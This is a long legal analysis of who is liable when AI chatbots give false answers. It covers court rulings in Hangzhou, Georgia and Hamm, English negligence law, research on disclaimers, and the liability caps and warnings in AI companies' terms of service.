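Liang also claimed compensation for being misled. He said that, because of the false information, he had lost a chance to apply and had spent money checking the facts and pursuing his rights. Because these losses were purely financial, he had to show that the developer had breached a duty of care.

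He could not avoid this by relying on strict liability for defective products, because the court classed the assistant as a service. It reasoned that:

- a general-purpose assistant has no specific purpose and no workable standard for inspecting its quality;
- its answers are not normally highly dangerous in themselves;
- the provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control them;
- strict liability could hold back the AI industry.

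The argument that a provider lacks control over its assistant's answers is weak. It may not be able to predict a particular answer, but it has far more influence over the answers than the user does. The judges also said that nobody could practically inspect an assistant's quality, yet when they decided whether the developer had been careless, they asked whether its assistant was as reliable as others on the market.

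That comparison was part of a three-part duty. The strictest part requires providers to screen out content that the law prohibits. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains in the same newspaper that this is an obligation of result, so a provider is at fault as soon as its system generates such content. Accuracy is only an obligation of means, which requires reasonable efforts but not a correct answer. According to CTILS, the court thought that checking every answer was not technically feasible.

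Providers must also disclose the assistant's limits prominently. When a question involves someone's safety or property, they must give a specific warning at that moment. Liang's assistant had notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat window.

The third part is to use the industry's common safeguards against error, so that the service is at least as reliable as the market average. Services for healthcare, psychological counselling or emotional companionship have to meet a higher standard. The developer had used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers, and had completed the security assessment that Chinese law requires. The court found that it had taken reasonable care.

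Liang would have lost even if the developer had been careless, because he offered no evidence of a missed application or any other loss. The court also found that the false information had not materially affected the decision about where to apply. The ruling is therefore a weaker guide to cases where a student believes such an answer and loses a place. Legal experts interviewed for a later Xinhua report in 浙江法治报 (2026) called the case unusual because the plaintiff had suffered no obvious loss and had used a general-purpose tool.

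The third part of the duty has two problems. The first is that an entire industry can be careless. In a 1932 case, two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings that working radios would have picked up. Hand held the tugs' owner liable for not fitting such radios, even though most tug owners did not supply them. The same Xinhua report cites a February 2025 study in which several popular models hallucinated on more than 19% of a factual test. If the market is that unreliable, a developer may match it and still mislead many people.

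The other problem is deciding which market's average to use. The University of Hong Kong's *AI大語言模型幻覺控制能力深度評測報告* (2025) compared how well 37 Chinese and American models avoided hallucination in Chinese. The best Chinese models were well behind the American leaders, so a developer might reach the Chinese average but not the international one. And if providers must match an average, roughly half will be in breach at any time. A minimum score on a public test would be easier to apply, though it would give developers a reason to train for the test.

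### Assumption of responsibility in English law

In England, a claim like Liang's might fail without the court considering how careful the developer had been, because courts there are reluctant to find a duty of care for statements that cause only financial loss. In the leading case, Hedley Byrne v Heller (1963), the advertising agency Hedley Byrne wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills, so its bank asked the client's bank, Heller. Heller replied, free of charge and "without responsibility", that the client was creditworthy for its ordinary business. The client soon went into liquidation, and Hedley Byrne lost £17,000.

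Hedley Byrne's claim failed because of the words "without responsibility". But the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that Heller would otherwise have owed it a duty of care, even though they had no contract. Such a duty arises when the speaker has assumed responsibility for the statement towards the person who relies on it, which a court can infer from the circumstances. It must also have been reasonable for the listener to rely on the statement, and foreseeable that they would.

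The UK Supreme Court's *Steel and another v NRAM Limited* (2018) shows that even very careless people can escape liability under this test. Jane Steel, a solicitor acting for a borrower, emailed the lender that the borrower was repaying the whole loan, when it was repaying only part. The lender gave up its security over the borrower's remaining property without checking its own file, and eventually lost almost £370,000. The judges called Steel's mistake "gross carelessness" but held that she had owed the lender no duty, because it should not have relied on the other side's solicitor for the terms of its own deal.

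Bird & Bird's *Bank references* explains that a speaker must also assume responsibility to an identifiable person or group, not to the world at large. An airline's customers are easily such a group. ChatGPT's users are harder to classify because they include people of every kind, asking about everything, and so resemble the "indeterminate class" that worried Cardozo. But ChatGPT writes each answer for the one person who asked for it, which makes the answer more like Heller's letter than a published balance sheet. Still, Heller knew what the inquiry was about, while nobody at OpenAI knows that a particular user is about to miss a deadline.

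### The UK Legal Statement

Few cases about AI liability have reached the English courts. In its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for new technology, tried to predict how judges would decide such cases. It published the final version on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement is not law, but Whittaker, one of the experts the drafters consulted, says in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have often cited the group's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

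The Taskforce thinks that contracts will settle most disputes and that negligence law can deal with most of the rest. It expects careless users of AI and developers of narrowly targeted applications to be liable for harm they could have foreseen. The developer of a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which others build, would usually not be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of it.

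That works well for a developer who sells a model to a hospital software firm and never learns what the firm does with it. It is less convincing for a company like OpenAI, which also runs the assistant. OpenAI can foresee that people will ask about legal deadlines, even if it may not foresee a question about fireworks in New South Wales.

An employer would be vicariously liable for an employee who used AI carelessly, but vicarious liability would not apply to the AI itself, because a program is not a person and cannot commit a wrong. Gabison and Xian's suggestion of vicarious liability for AI agents would therefore need a change in English law. The Taskforce reaches a similar result in another way. It considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

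Some organisations also have duties they cannot pass on. A hospital trust in the National Health Service would be liable to a patient for a fault in another company's diagnostic tool even if the trust had taken every reasonable step, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. The trust could then ask the tool's developer to contribute.

The Taskforce first considers who made a chatbot's false statement. It expects courts to attribute a chatbot's words to a business that presents the chatbot as speaking for it, as Air Canada did. But it doubts that a developer makes any statement to the people who use a chatbot. It also thinks a company that only passes on text labelled as AI-generated, with no knowledge or belief about it, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy. This differs greatly from the Munich court's view of Google's summaries. An English court that followed the Taskforce might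 never consider how well Google had tested them.

A user of a general-purpose assistant may still have an argument. A&O Shearman notes that a provider can make implied claims about how it developed and tested its tool, or about the tool's accuracy. Inland Fireworks could in theory argue that OpenAI had implied a level of reliability it had no basis for, instead of suing over the wrong address. The company would need to show what OpenAI had implied and that the company had relied on it.

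If a court finds a duty, the Taskforce suggests looking for carelessness in decisions about design, testing and deployment rather than in the false answer itself, according to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May. A claimant would then have to identify a specific failure, such as a lookup the system lacked or a topic the developer didn't test. The tribunal in Moffatt v. Air Canada never identified a failure of this kind. To get compensation regardless of care, a claimant needs a contract that promises it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, writing about the January 2026 draft, give the example of a warranty that a system will reach a certain level of accuracy. A developer that misses that level has broken the contract however careful it was. Consumers, unlike large business customers, can't negotiate for such a term.

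The Taskforce also suggests that an application developer who sends out updates to fix known risks is more likely to have assumed a duty of care, which could discourage developers from sending them. A&O Shearman think the effect is probably small, because a developer who leaves a known fault alone is more likely to face a claim and, if a court finds a duty anyway, more likely to lose.

### A proposed legal duty to tell the truth

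Under both the Hangzhou ruling and the UK statement, a general-purpose assistant can give a confident and false answer without anyone being liable. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, argue that providers should have a new duty. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Developers do not design language models to tell the truth above all else. Truthfulness competes with helpfulness, profit and other aims, so the models are only "incidental truth tellers".
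2. People tend to believe fluent, confident answers, and the notices telling them not to are easy to miss.
3. The result is "careless speech", which a reasonable user would take as factual but which has at least one of several defects. It may contain errors or invented references, leave out vital context, rely on one school of thought, or give no sign of uncertainty.
4. Careless speech misinforms individuals. As it accumulates it also damages science, education and the stock of knowledge that a society shares.
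5. Existing European law does little about this. Its duties to tell the truth mostly apply to particular professions, sectors and state bodies.
6. Voluntary technical fixes are not enough. In a University of Oxford (2024) summary of the paper, Wachter says that current incentives favour reducing liability and maximising profit over making the technology more truthful.

The paper concludes that the law should require providers to minimise careless speech, and that open, democratic processes should help decide how providers align their models with the truth. Despite the paper's title, this would be an obligation of means, which does not require providers to be right every time. The Hangzhou court's duty over accuracy is also an obligation of means, but the proposal covers honesty as well as accuracy. In Hangzhou, a general notice that answers may be wrong was enough. Under the proposal, a confident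 answer to a question on which the model has little information could be a breach even with such a notice on the screen.

The fourth premise matters to anyone seeking compensation. Wachter and colleagues set aside financial losses and other harm to individuals because they think existing law already deals with them. The Hangzhou ruling and the UK statement suggest that this is too optimistic for people who use general-purpose assistants. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes a stronger claim about defamation, arguing that no new legal category is needed because an error from a carelessly designed or operated machine is no different from a human slip. That may be true where the law already recognises a duty, as it does over people's reputations, but it doesn't help someone who lost only money and was owed no duty.

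Wachter and colleagues concede that providers cannot eliminate every falsehood, because that would require a complete and widely accepted body of knowledge to check answers against, and none exists. They argue that providers can still do better by curating training data, using expert feedback and having outsiders audit their models. But a court or regulator would still have to decide how much of this is enough. That is manageable for a filing address, which is either right or wrong, but much harder when the complaint is that an answer about philosophy drew too heavily on Western thinkers, which also counts as careless speech.

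The other main objection is free expression. If the state can penalise untrue answers, officials or judges have to decide what is true, and providers may avoid disputed subjects. American courts have long been wary of this. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) cites a long line of similar decisions, along with law professor Jane Bambauer's view that nobody owes strangers a general duty to publish accurate information.

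The comparison with a book is limited because the encyclopedia's publisher was addressing anyone who might buy it, while an assistant answers one person's question and can ask how they intend to use the answer. Some American courts have also allowed negligent misrepresentation claims over objective, verifiable facts. A duty confined to such facts would avoid most of the free-expression problem and would cover filing addresses and visa rules, but not the one-sided accounts of history and science that worry Wachter and colleagues most.

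### One question put to three assistants

Suppose a woman who is 33 weeks pregnant with twins asks an AI assistant whether she can fly home on Tuesday. Her airline does not carry women expecting twins after 32 weeks. The assistant tells her she can, so she buys a ticket, and staff turn her away at the gate.

If the airline's own chatbot gave the answer, she has a good claim for the fare. The airline wrote the rule, its customers are an identifiable group, and it presented the chatbot as its representative. Testing would have been easy, since staff could have asked the chatbot about every week of pregnancy and compared the answers with the rule. If the airline had done this and the chatbot still gave a rare wrong answer, the airline might have taken reasonable care. Whether flying is safe for her is a medical question, and a careful airline would have its chatbot refer her to a doctor or midwife.

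A general-purpose assistant does not know which airline she is using unless it asks. The Hangzhou court would ask whether competing assistants looked up such rules, and whether this one had warned her at that moment, because her safety was involved. In England she would struggle to recover the fare, because it is a purely financial loss and the provider has probably not assumed responsibility for it. If the staff had let her board and she had been harmed during the flight, she would not need to show an assumption of responsibility in the same way. But she would have to prove that the provider should have foreseen the harm and that a better answer would have prevented it.

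The provider of a specialist pregnancy assistant could hardly claim that this kind of question was unforeseeable. The Hangzhou court would expect more of such an assistant than of a general-purpose one, and the Taskforce considers developers of narrow applications more exposed to liability. Reasonable care would probably include having obstetricians or midwives test the assistant's answers, and designing it to ask about complications before it gives any advice about flying. The airline's rule is outside the assistant's speciality, so the provider could argue that it had taken responsibility only for the medical side. That argument would be much stronger if the assistant had told her to check with the airline.

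If her airline has no such rule and she flies home without trouble, she has lost nothing, so she has no negligence claim. A general-purpose assistant's plain "yes" could still breach the duty that Wachter and colleagues propose, because it left out that airlines' rules differ and that the risk depends on her health. A regulator would have to enforce the duty here, since she would have no reason to complain.

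## Reliance, warnings and terms of service

A claimant who proves that a company made a careless false statement must also prove that they reasonably relied on it. The statement must have changed what the claimant did, so a traveller who bought a ticket before asking about visas cannot say the answer caused that expense. An ordinary person in the claimant's position must also have been entitled to trust the statement, given what was at stake, how easily the claimant could have checked it, and what they knew about the source.

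An English court can reduce the damages if it decides that a claimant was entitled to rely on a statement but should have taken more care. A claimant who was 40% to blame for a £5,000 loss would receive £3,000.

AI companies usually respond to such claims by pointing to a disclaimer, which can mean three things. The first is a general on-screen notice, such as a line under the chat box warning that the assistant can make mistakes, which stays the same whatever the user asks. The second is a caution about a specific answer, given within it, for example that a tribunal's filing address may have changed and the user should check its website. The third is a contract term that excludes the company's liability or caps it at a fixed sum, usually in terms of service that the user accepted when opening an account.

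A warning helps the company argue that the user should have known better, or that the company took reasonable care. A contract term can protect the company even if it was careless and the user's trust was reasonable. In Hedley Byrne v Heller, the words "without responsibility" were in the bank's reply, where the reader could hardly miss them, whereas AI companies put similar words in long online contracts.

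### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT first said it could not open the link, but after further requests it produced a summary saying the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the lawsuit made no such accusation, and never published the claim, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*.

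Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in a Georgia state court. The court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024 (Gwinnett County Superior Court filing, 2025). On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial.

In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing "actual facts" about the claimant, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have read the summary that way. She wrote that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it sometimes gives inaccurate information, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). OpenAI's expert also pointed to contradictions in the conversation.

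Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. Cason replied that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. She relied on OpenAI's efforts to warn users and on its expert's opinion that the company led the industry in reducing errors. That opinion is thin evidence of reasonable care, because it came from the defendant's own expert and an industry leader can still be careless.

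Walters would have lost even if OpenAI had been negligent. As a public figure, he had to prove "actual malice", which in American defamation law means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. He also suffered no actual damage, and he could not get punitive damages because he never asked OpenAI for a correction.

Companies can cite the ruling when users sue over lost money, but only part of it applies to those cases. Cason was deciding how a reader would understand a statement about someone else, and Walters had not shown that the only reader, Riehl, believed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). A user who sues over their own loss believed the answer and acted on it. Riehl was also unusually well placed to doubt ChatGPT, because he was a journalist asking about a document that ChatGPT had responded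 it could not open. Someone who asks about a pension rule usually has no document to check the answer against.

Cason's reasoning about care applies more directly. If other judges follow it, a user will not win just by proving that the company knew its assistant sometimes hallucinated, and the company's warnings will count as precautions. But Cason is one trial judge's decision, and in Google's case the Munich court gave little weight to users' general awareness that AI makes mistakes.

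### Whether a warning makes reliance unreasonable

A company could defend a user's claim with the following argument:

1. A user can recover a loss only if it was reasonable to act on the answer.
2. The company warned users that answers may be wrong and that they should check them.
3. This user saw the warning, or at least accepted terms that contained it.
4. A reasonable person who knows that a source may be wrong checks it before making an important decision.
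5. This user could have checked.
6. A user who acted without checking therefore did not rely reasonably.

Brenda Leong, a lawyer at ZwillGen, says in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* that people have some responsibility to understand that a machine is not their lawyer, doctor or financial adviser.

Inland Fireworks would find the argument hard to answer because it had a lot at stake and could easily have checked. The argument is much weaker against someone with chest pain who asks whether to go to the hospital, since going may be the only way to check.

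Even when checking is possible, users can't tell from a general notice which answers to check, because the same notice appears under right and wrong ones. If an assistant is right 95 times out of 100, a user who checks everything makes 95 unnecessary checks and gains little from asking. Most people will check only the answers that look doubtful, but a hallucination often looks as reliable as a correct answer. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) acknowledges this, warning that answers may be wrong "even if they appear accurate because of their level of detail or specificity".

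Another reply is that a company that sells a product for its answers invites people to trust them, so it should not be able to call that trust unreasonable when an answer is wrong. For example, from October 2025 Microsoft described its assistant Copilot in its terms as "for entertainment purposes only" and told users not to rely on it for important advice, while promising on its product pages to "transform the way you work" (The Next Web, 2026). When users noticed, Microsoft said that Copilot was meant for all uses (Windows Latest's *Microsoft denies Copilot is only for entertainment purpose*, 2026) and confirmed that the wording needed updating (ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms*). A judge is unlikely to accept that an office worker should have treated Copilot only as entertainment.

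The House of Lords accepted a similar reply in Smith v Eric S Bush (1989). A valuer inspected a modest house for a mortgage lender, which passed the report to the buyer with a disclaimer of responsibility. The valuer had not noticed that a chimney had lost its support, and it later collapsed into the house. The judges held him liable despite the disclaimer because he knew that buyers of such houses usually relied on the lender's valuation, because many could not easily afford their own survey, and because he could insure against mistakes.

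The comparison fits paid and specialised assistants best, because the valuer was paid to inspect one particular house, while a free general-purpose assistant answers almost any question from anyone. But the case shows that a "without responsibility" disclaimer may defeat a claim by an advertising agency, as in Hedley Byrne, yet fail to defeat one by an ordinary consumer.

A fair rule would give a general warning significant weight only when the user could easily have checked a simple fact. A warning in the answer itself should carry more weight. If ChatGPT had told Inland Fireworks that it could not confirm the address, the company would have had almost no excuse for relying on that address.

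### Whether users notice warnings

The company's argument also depends on people noticing warnings and responding sensibly to them. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people rarely read online terms. In one cited experiment, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 students sign up for a made-up social network, and 98% failed to notice trick clauses in its terms, including one that required users to hand over their first-born child as payment.

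A warning next to the answer is easier to see than one in the terms of service. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) had 400 people answer logic and estimation problems, first alone and then again after seeing advice from a language model. A disclaimer and two other ways of discouraging blind trust made participants less likely to follow bad advice, but generally didn't make them better at deciding which advice to follow.

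In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of expressing doubt within an AI's answer. They asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them access to answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

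These experiments suggest that a warning about a specific answer helps people more than a general notice that is always shown, as long as the assistant expresses doubt when it is likely to be wrong. But the participants had little to lose. Someone facing a deadline may check more carefully, or may not have time to check.

Developers seem to have moved away from medical disclaimers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to 17 language models, three times each, between February and April 2025. They took the questions from common internet searches, with equal numbers on symptoms, emergencies, medication, mental health and test results. They counted the answers containing a disclaimer that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice.

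The share of medical answers that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for those from 2024 and 0.97% for those from 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication. Among the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them in 1.8% of answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2.1%. Across all years, disclaimers appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment but only 4.8% of those about emergencies.

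Sharma and colleagues also tested the models on 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin images, and reported that the rate of disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure does not match their own results, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type, and the average over the four 2025 models is about 10%.

Their narrow definition of a disclaimer excluded advice to see a doctor, so an answer that told someone to call an ambulance could be recorded as having none. They also used the models through programming interfaces, so the count leaves out any notice that ChatGPT or Gemini displays around the conversation. The results therefore show that the stock disclaimer has almost disappeared, but not that the medical advice has become less careful. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

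The disappearance of these disclaimers still matters in a lawsuit. The Hangzhou court expected a specific warning at the moment a question involves someone's safety, and a company whose assistant gives none has to rely on its general notice and its contract. Restoring the stock sentence "I am not a doctor" would only partly solve the problem, because it is equally true whether the answer is right or wrong.

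### The contract terms

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover users outside Europe, provide ChatGPT "as is" and don't promise that it is accurate. Users agree to check its answers and not to treat them as a sole source of factual information or a substitute for professional advice. Anthropic goes further and tells users not to rely on any answer from Claude without independently confirming it.

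Pandit and colleagues examined the terms of six assistants, including Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, as they stood in November 2025. No company promised accuracy, all six made users responsible for what the assistant produced, and paying customers got the same terms as free users.

Many terms of service also restrict how users can bring claims. Arbitration replaces the court with a private decision-maker, and a class-action waiver prevents people with similar claims from suing together. Microsoft requires both for Copilot users in the United States. OpenAI does too, but lets users opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account and allows individual claims in small-claims courts.

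| Company | Accuracy warning | Cap on liability in the US | Disputes in the US | Professional advice | Consumers in the UK and EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Check answers; not a sole source of facts | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Arbitration, with an opt-out; small claims allowed; no class actions | Answers are no substitute for it | No cap; promise of reasonable skill and care; local courts |
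| Anthropic (Claude) | Confirm every answer independently | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Courts in San Francisco | No reliance on Claude for securities trading or financial-product advice | 6 months' fees or £100/€100, with exceptions; local courts |
| Google (Gemini) | No promise of accuracy | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater (2024 terms) | Courts in California | Users should not rely on Gemini for it | Local law applies |
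| Microsoft (Copilot) | May make mistakes; not for important advice (April 2026) | One month's fee, or $10 if free (2023 terms) | Arbitration; no class actions | Covered by the accuracy warning | Local law applies |

Some of these rules conflict with how people use the products. Anthropic's users agree not to rely on Claude to buy or sell securities or to get advice about financial products, so a customer who lost savings by following Claude's advice on shares would have broken the contract.

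OpenAI has narrowed a similar rule. In October 2025 it banned the use of its tools for "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* points out that ChatGPT still answered such questions. OpenAI could therefore have accused users of breaking its rules by acting on ChatGPT's advice. In OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, the ban applies to people who build or offer AI tools that give such advice to others, so someone asking about their own divorce no longer appears to break it.

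### A $5,000 loss under OpenAI's cap

Suppose a ChatGPT subscriber in Ohio who pays $20 a month acts on a wrong answer about a visa and loses $5,000 on flights and hotels. The cap is $240, because twelve months of her fees exceed $100. She would bear at least $4,760 of the loss, even if she proved that OpenAI had been careless. For the cap to cover the whole loss, she would have to pay about $417 a month. A user of the free version could recover at most $100.

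She might not get the $240 either. OpenAI also excludes "indirect" and "consequential" damages, and its lawyers would argue that the flights and hotels fall into those categories because those losses resulted from what she did with the answer. She could reply that the cap doesn't cover a negligence claim, because it limits liability "under these Terms" and negligence arises under the general law. Users of Claude could not make that argument, because Anthropic's cap expressly covers negligence. Anthropic also excludes direct damages, so its cap matters only if a court refuses to enforce that exclusion.

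A $5,000 claim is small enough for many small-claims courts, but the cap would still apply there. It may also apply to Inland Fireworks, because OpenAI uses these terms for individual accounts in Australia too. Unless Australian law overrides the cap, it would limit a claim for up to $180,000 to a year's subscription fees or $100. The cap should not affect people like Walters or Ashley MacIsaac, who are suing over what an assistant said about them to others, because they need no contract with the company to bring such a claim.

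### Limits on unfair terms

How far a court will enforce such terms depends largely on where the user lives. Under the European Union's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a standard term that a consumer had no chance to negotiate is not binding on them if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights to the consumer's detriment. The EU's highest court asks whether the company, dealing fairly, could have expected the consumer to agree to the term in individual negotiations. The directive also lists terms that may be unfair, such as those that exclude liability for death or injury or restrict the consumer's right to go to court.

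The United Kingdom's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has a similar test and some outright bans. A company cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. If a consumer pays for a service, the company cannot exclude its duty to provide it with reasonable care and skill. It can limit what it owes for breaking that duty, but not below the price paid, and the limit must still be fair.

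These laws help explain why the companies write separate terms for Europe. In its *Europe Terms of Use*, which also cover the United Kingdom, OpenAI promises consumers "reasonable skill and care" and accepts responsibility for loss that was reasonably foreseeable or that it caused by breaking the terms. The terms set no monetary limit on this liability, and consumers can sue in their local courts.

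That promise could matter a good deal in England, because courts there are reluctant to find a duty of care over purely financial loss and a contract claim does not need one. If ChatGPT had been the assistant that wrongly told the pregnant woman she could fly, she could sue OpenAI for the fare under the contract. She would still have to show that OpenAI had not used reasonable skill and care. OpenAI would reply that the same contract required her to check the answer.

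Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the United Kingdom keep a cap of six months' fees or £100, with exceptions for death, injury, fraud and any other liability that the law does not allow Anthropic to limit. But the section is badly drafted, because it makes Anthropic responsible for foreseeable loss caused by its negligence, then caps all liability "except as otherwise set out in this Section". A customer could argue that this exception removes foreseeable loss from the cap. The argument has some force because courts must read an ambiguous consumer term in the consumer's favour.

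The terms that Anthropic uses in the rest of Europe close that gap by limiting the exceptions to a specific list. Free users there also keep their legal rights over the quality of the service, while the British terms mention those rights only for paying subscribers. EU law gives such rights to many people who provide personal data instead of money.

Whether a £100 cap is fair remains open. Anthropic could say that a cheap service that answers questions on any subject cannot insure every user against every loss. A customer could reply that nobody can negotiate the cap and that the company is better able to spread the cost of mistakes. Pandit and colleagues argue that such terms are probably unfair because users bear responsibility for answers they cannot control, but accept that courts have yet to settle how parts of consumer law apply to these services.

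A company might also try to avoid the fairness test, which does not cover plainly worded terms that define the main thing being sold. It could argue that it sells text that may be wrong, and that its warnings only describe the product. Pandit and colleagues found that none of the six companies clearly described what its service does, which makes this defence less convincing.

People who use an assistant for work lose much of this protection. If a self-employed plumber in Leeds asks ChatGPT about value added tax, OpenAI's business terms apply, which restore the $100 cap and California law. Anthropic's British and European consumer terms forbid business use.

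American law has no general fairness test like Europe's, but a court can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, usually one that the company imposed unfairly and that is also harshly one-sided. In California, whose law governs the American terms of OpenAI and Anthropic, courts will not let a company excuse its own fraud or intentional harm, and generally not its gross negligence. An ordinary hallucination is unlikely to count as any of these. Federal law also strongly protects arbitration clauses. In AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion (2011), a dispute over about $30 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free, the US Supreme Court held that this law overrode a California rule against many class-action waivers.

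### Companies that guarantee their answers

Some software companies accept responsibility for mistakes. Intuit, which makes the American tax program TurboTax, has for years promised to pay any penalty and interest that the tax authorities charge a customer because of a calculation error in the program. It doesn't pay the extra tax, which the customer owed anyway. The guarantee covers only calculations, so it doesn't compensate a customer who types in the wrong income or misunderstands which expenses are deductible.

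The two Romanian taxpayers who followed a chatbot's advice had to pay penalties and interest, which a guarantee like Intuit's covers when a calculation error causes them. Such a guarantee would not have helped them, because the chatbot misinformed them about what they owed and their calculations may have been correct. For the same reason, if a tax program includes an AI assistant, the guarantee may not cover the assistant's explanations of the law.

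Intuit can make its promise because a tax calculation has a right answer, so its staff can test the program before anyone uses it. A company could make a similar promise for a narrow set of chatbot answers. In the earlier example of filing addresses, the automatic lookup left an expected loss of ten cents a question. The company could cover that loss by charging ten cents more per question, as long as it knew its error rate and the guarantee did not attract people with unusually large sums at stake.

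Microsoft, OpenAI and other AI companies already take some responsibility for their models' output by promising, subject to conditions, to defend many business customers against copyright claims over it. Large customers were worried enough about copyright to demand this protection before buying, but a consumer who asks an assistant about a visa has no such bargaining power.

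## Consumer protection law on misleading answers

Consumer protection law bans misleading commercial practices, meaning things a business says, does or leaves out that are likely to deceive an average consumer and to influence a decision such as whether to buy. It can apply to a wrong answer even when nobody has lost anything, unlike a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which requires someone who relied on the answer and suffered a loss as a result.

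A regulator enforcing consumer protection law usually doesn't have to prove carelessness, which the tribunal in Moffatt v. Air Canada had to find before it could award damages. If a furniture shop's chatbot tells visitors that a sofa is fire-resistant and it isn't, the regulator has to show that the answer was false and that fire resistance matters to people who buy sofas. A customer suing for negligent misrepresentation would also have to show that the shop was careless and what the answer cost them. But a customer who wins gets damages, while a regulator usually gets an order to stop or a fine, which normally goes to the state.

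### The Hamm ruling

Aesthetify, a company in Recklinghausen, Germany, offers minimally invasive beauty treatments. Its managing directors are doctors who call themselves "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). A chatbot on the company's website answered questions and booked appointments.

On 3 April 2025 somebody asked the chatbot whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said they were and offered an appointment. Asked two more questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and then in "aesthetic treatments". In Germany, a specialist (*Facharzt*) is a doctor who has completed recognised further training and passed an examination. Neither man had done so, and there is no specialist title in "aesthetic medicine" or "aesthetic treatments".

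A week later the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW sent Aesthetify a warning letter asking for €260 towards the organisation's costs and a signed undertaking not to repeat the claims, with a penalty for breaking it. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off at once. It later instructed the chatbot to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the word *Facharzt*, and added a filter to keep the word out of the answers. It admitted the mistake, calling it a regrettable technical oversight, but did not sign the undertaking or pay. The organisation sued in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, which hears such cases at first instance, and won on every point on 12 May 2026 (case I-4 UKl 3/25).

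Aesthetify mainly argued that the answers were not its own conduct. It said the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, so no human had decided to make these claims. It also said an outside firm had built the chatbot using only Aesthetify's web pages and lists of common questions, which did not contain the false titles.

The judges replied that a company can act through software. In 2021 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had held a company responsible for contracts produced by its online document generator, although no person had worked on them individually. Aesthetify had likewise chosen to put the chatbot on its website and had set its limits. The judges treated the repair as proof of this control, because Aesthetify could hardly have stopped the false answers so easily without having influence over them.

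Aesthetify also wanted the court to treat the chatbot as a third party. German law sometimes makes a business responsible for other people's violations, as when sellers break the rules on an online marketplace, but only if the business failed to take reasonable precautions. The judges refused to apply this more lenient test because the chatbot was a tool Aesthetify used to communicate, not a third party. Eckert (2026) concludes in *Liability for AI* that a company is responsible for its chatbot's false statements even if it trained the chatbot only on accurate data.

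The judges added that Aesthetify would also have lost under the lenient test. People considering a cosmetic procedure want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and Aesthetify had advertised the specialist titles of its other doctors. A careful company would have expected the question, realised that the chatbot might hallucinate an answer, and made the same repair before launch.

Aesthetify finally argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles, which were correct. The judges answered that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that a company whose customers distrusted chatbots would not have installed one. They cited no research for this, and Kemp's Gallup study found limited trust in AI's financial guidance. Still, visitors have more reason to believe a clinic's own chatbot about who its doctors are, because it should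 have accurate information about them.

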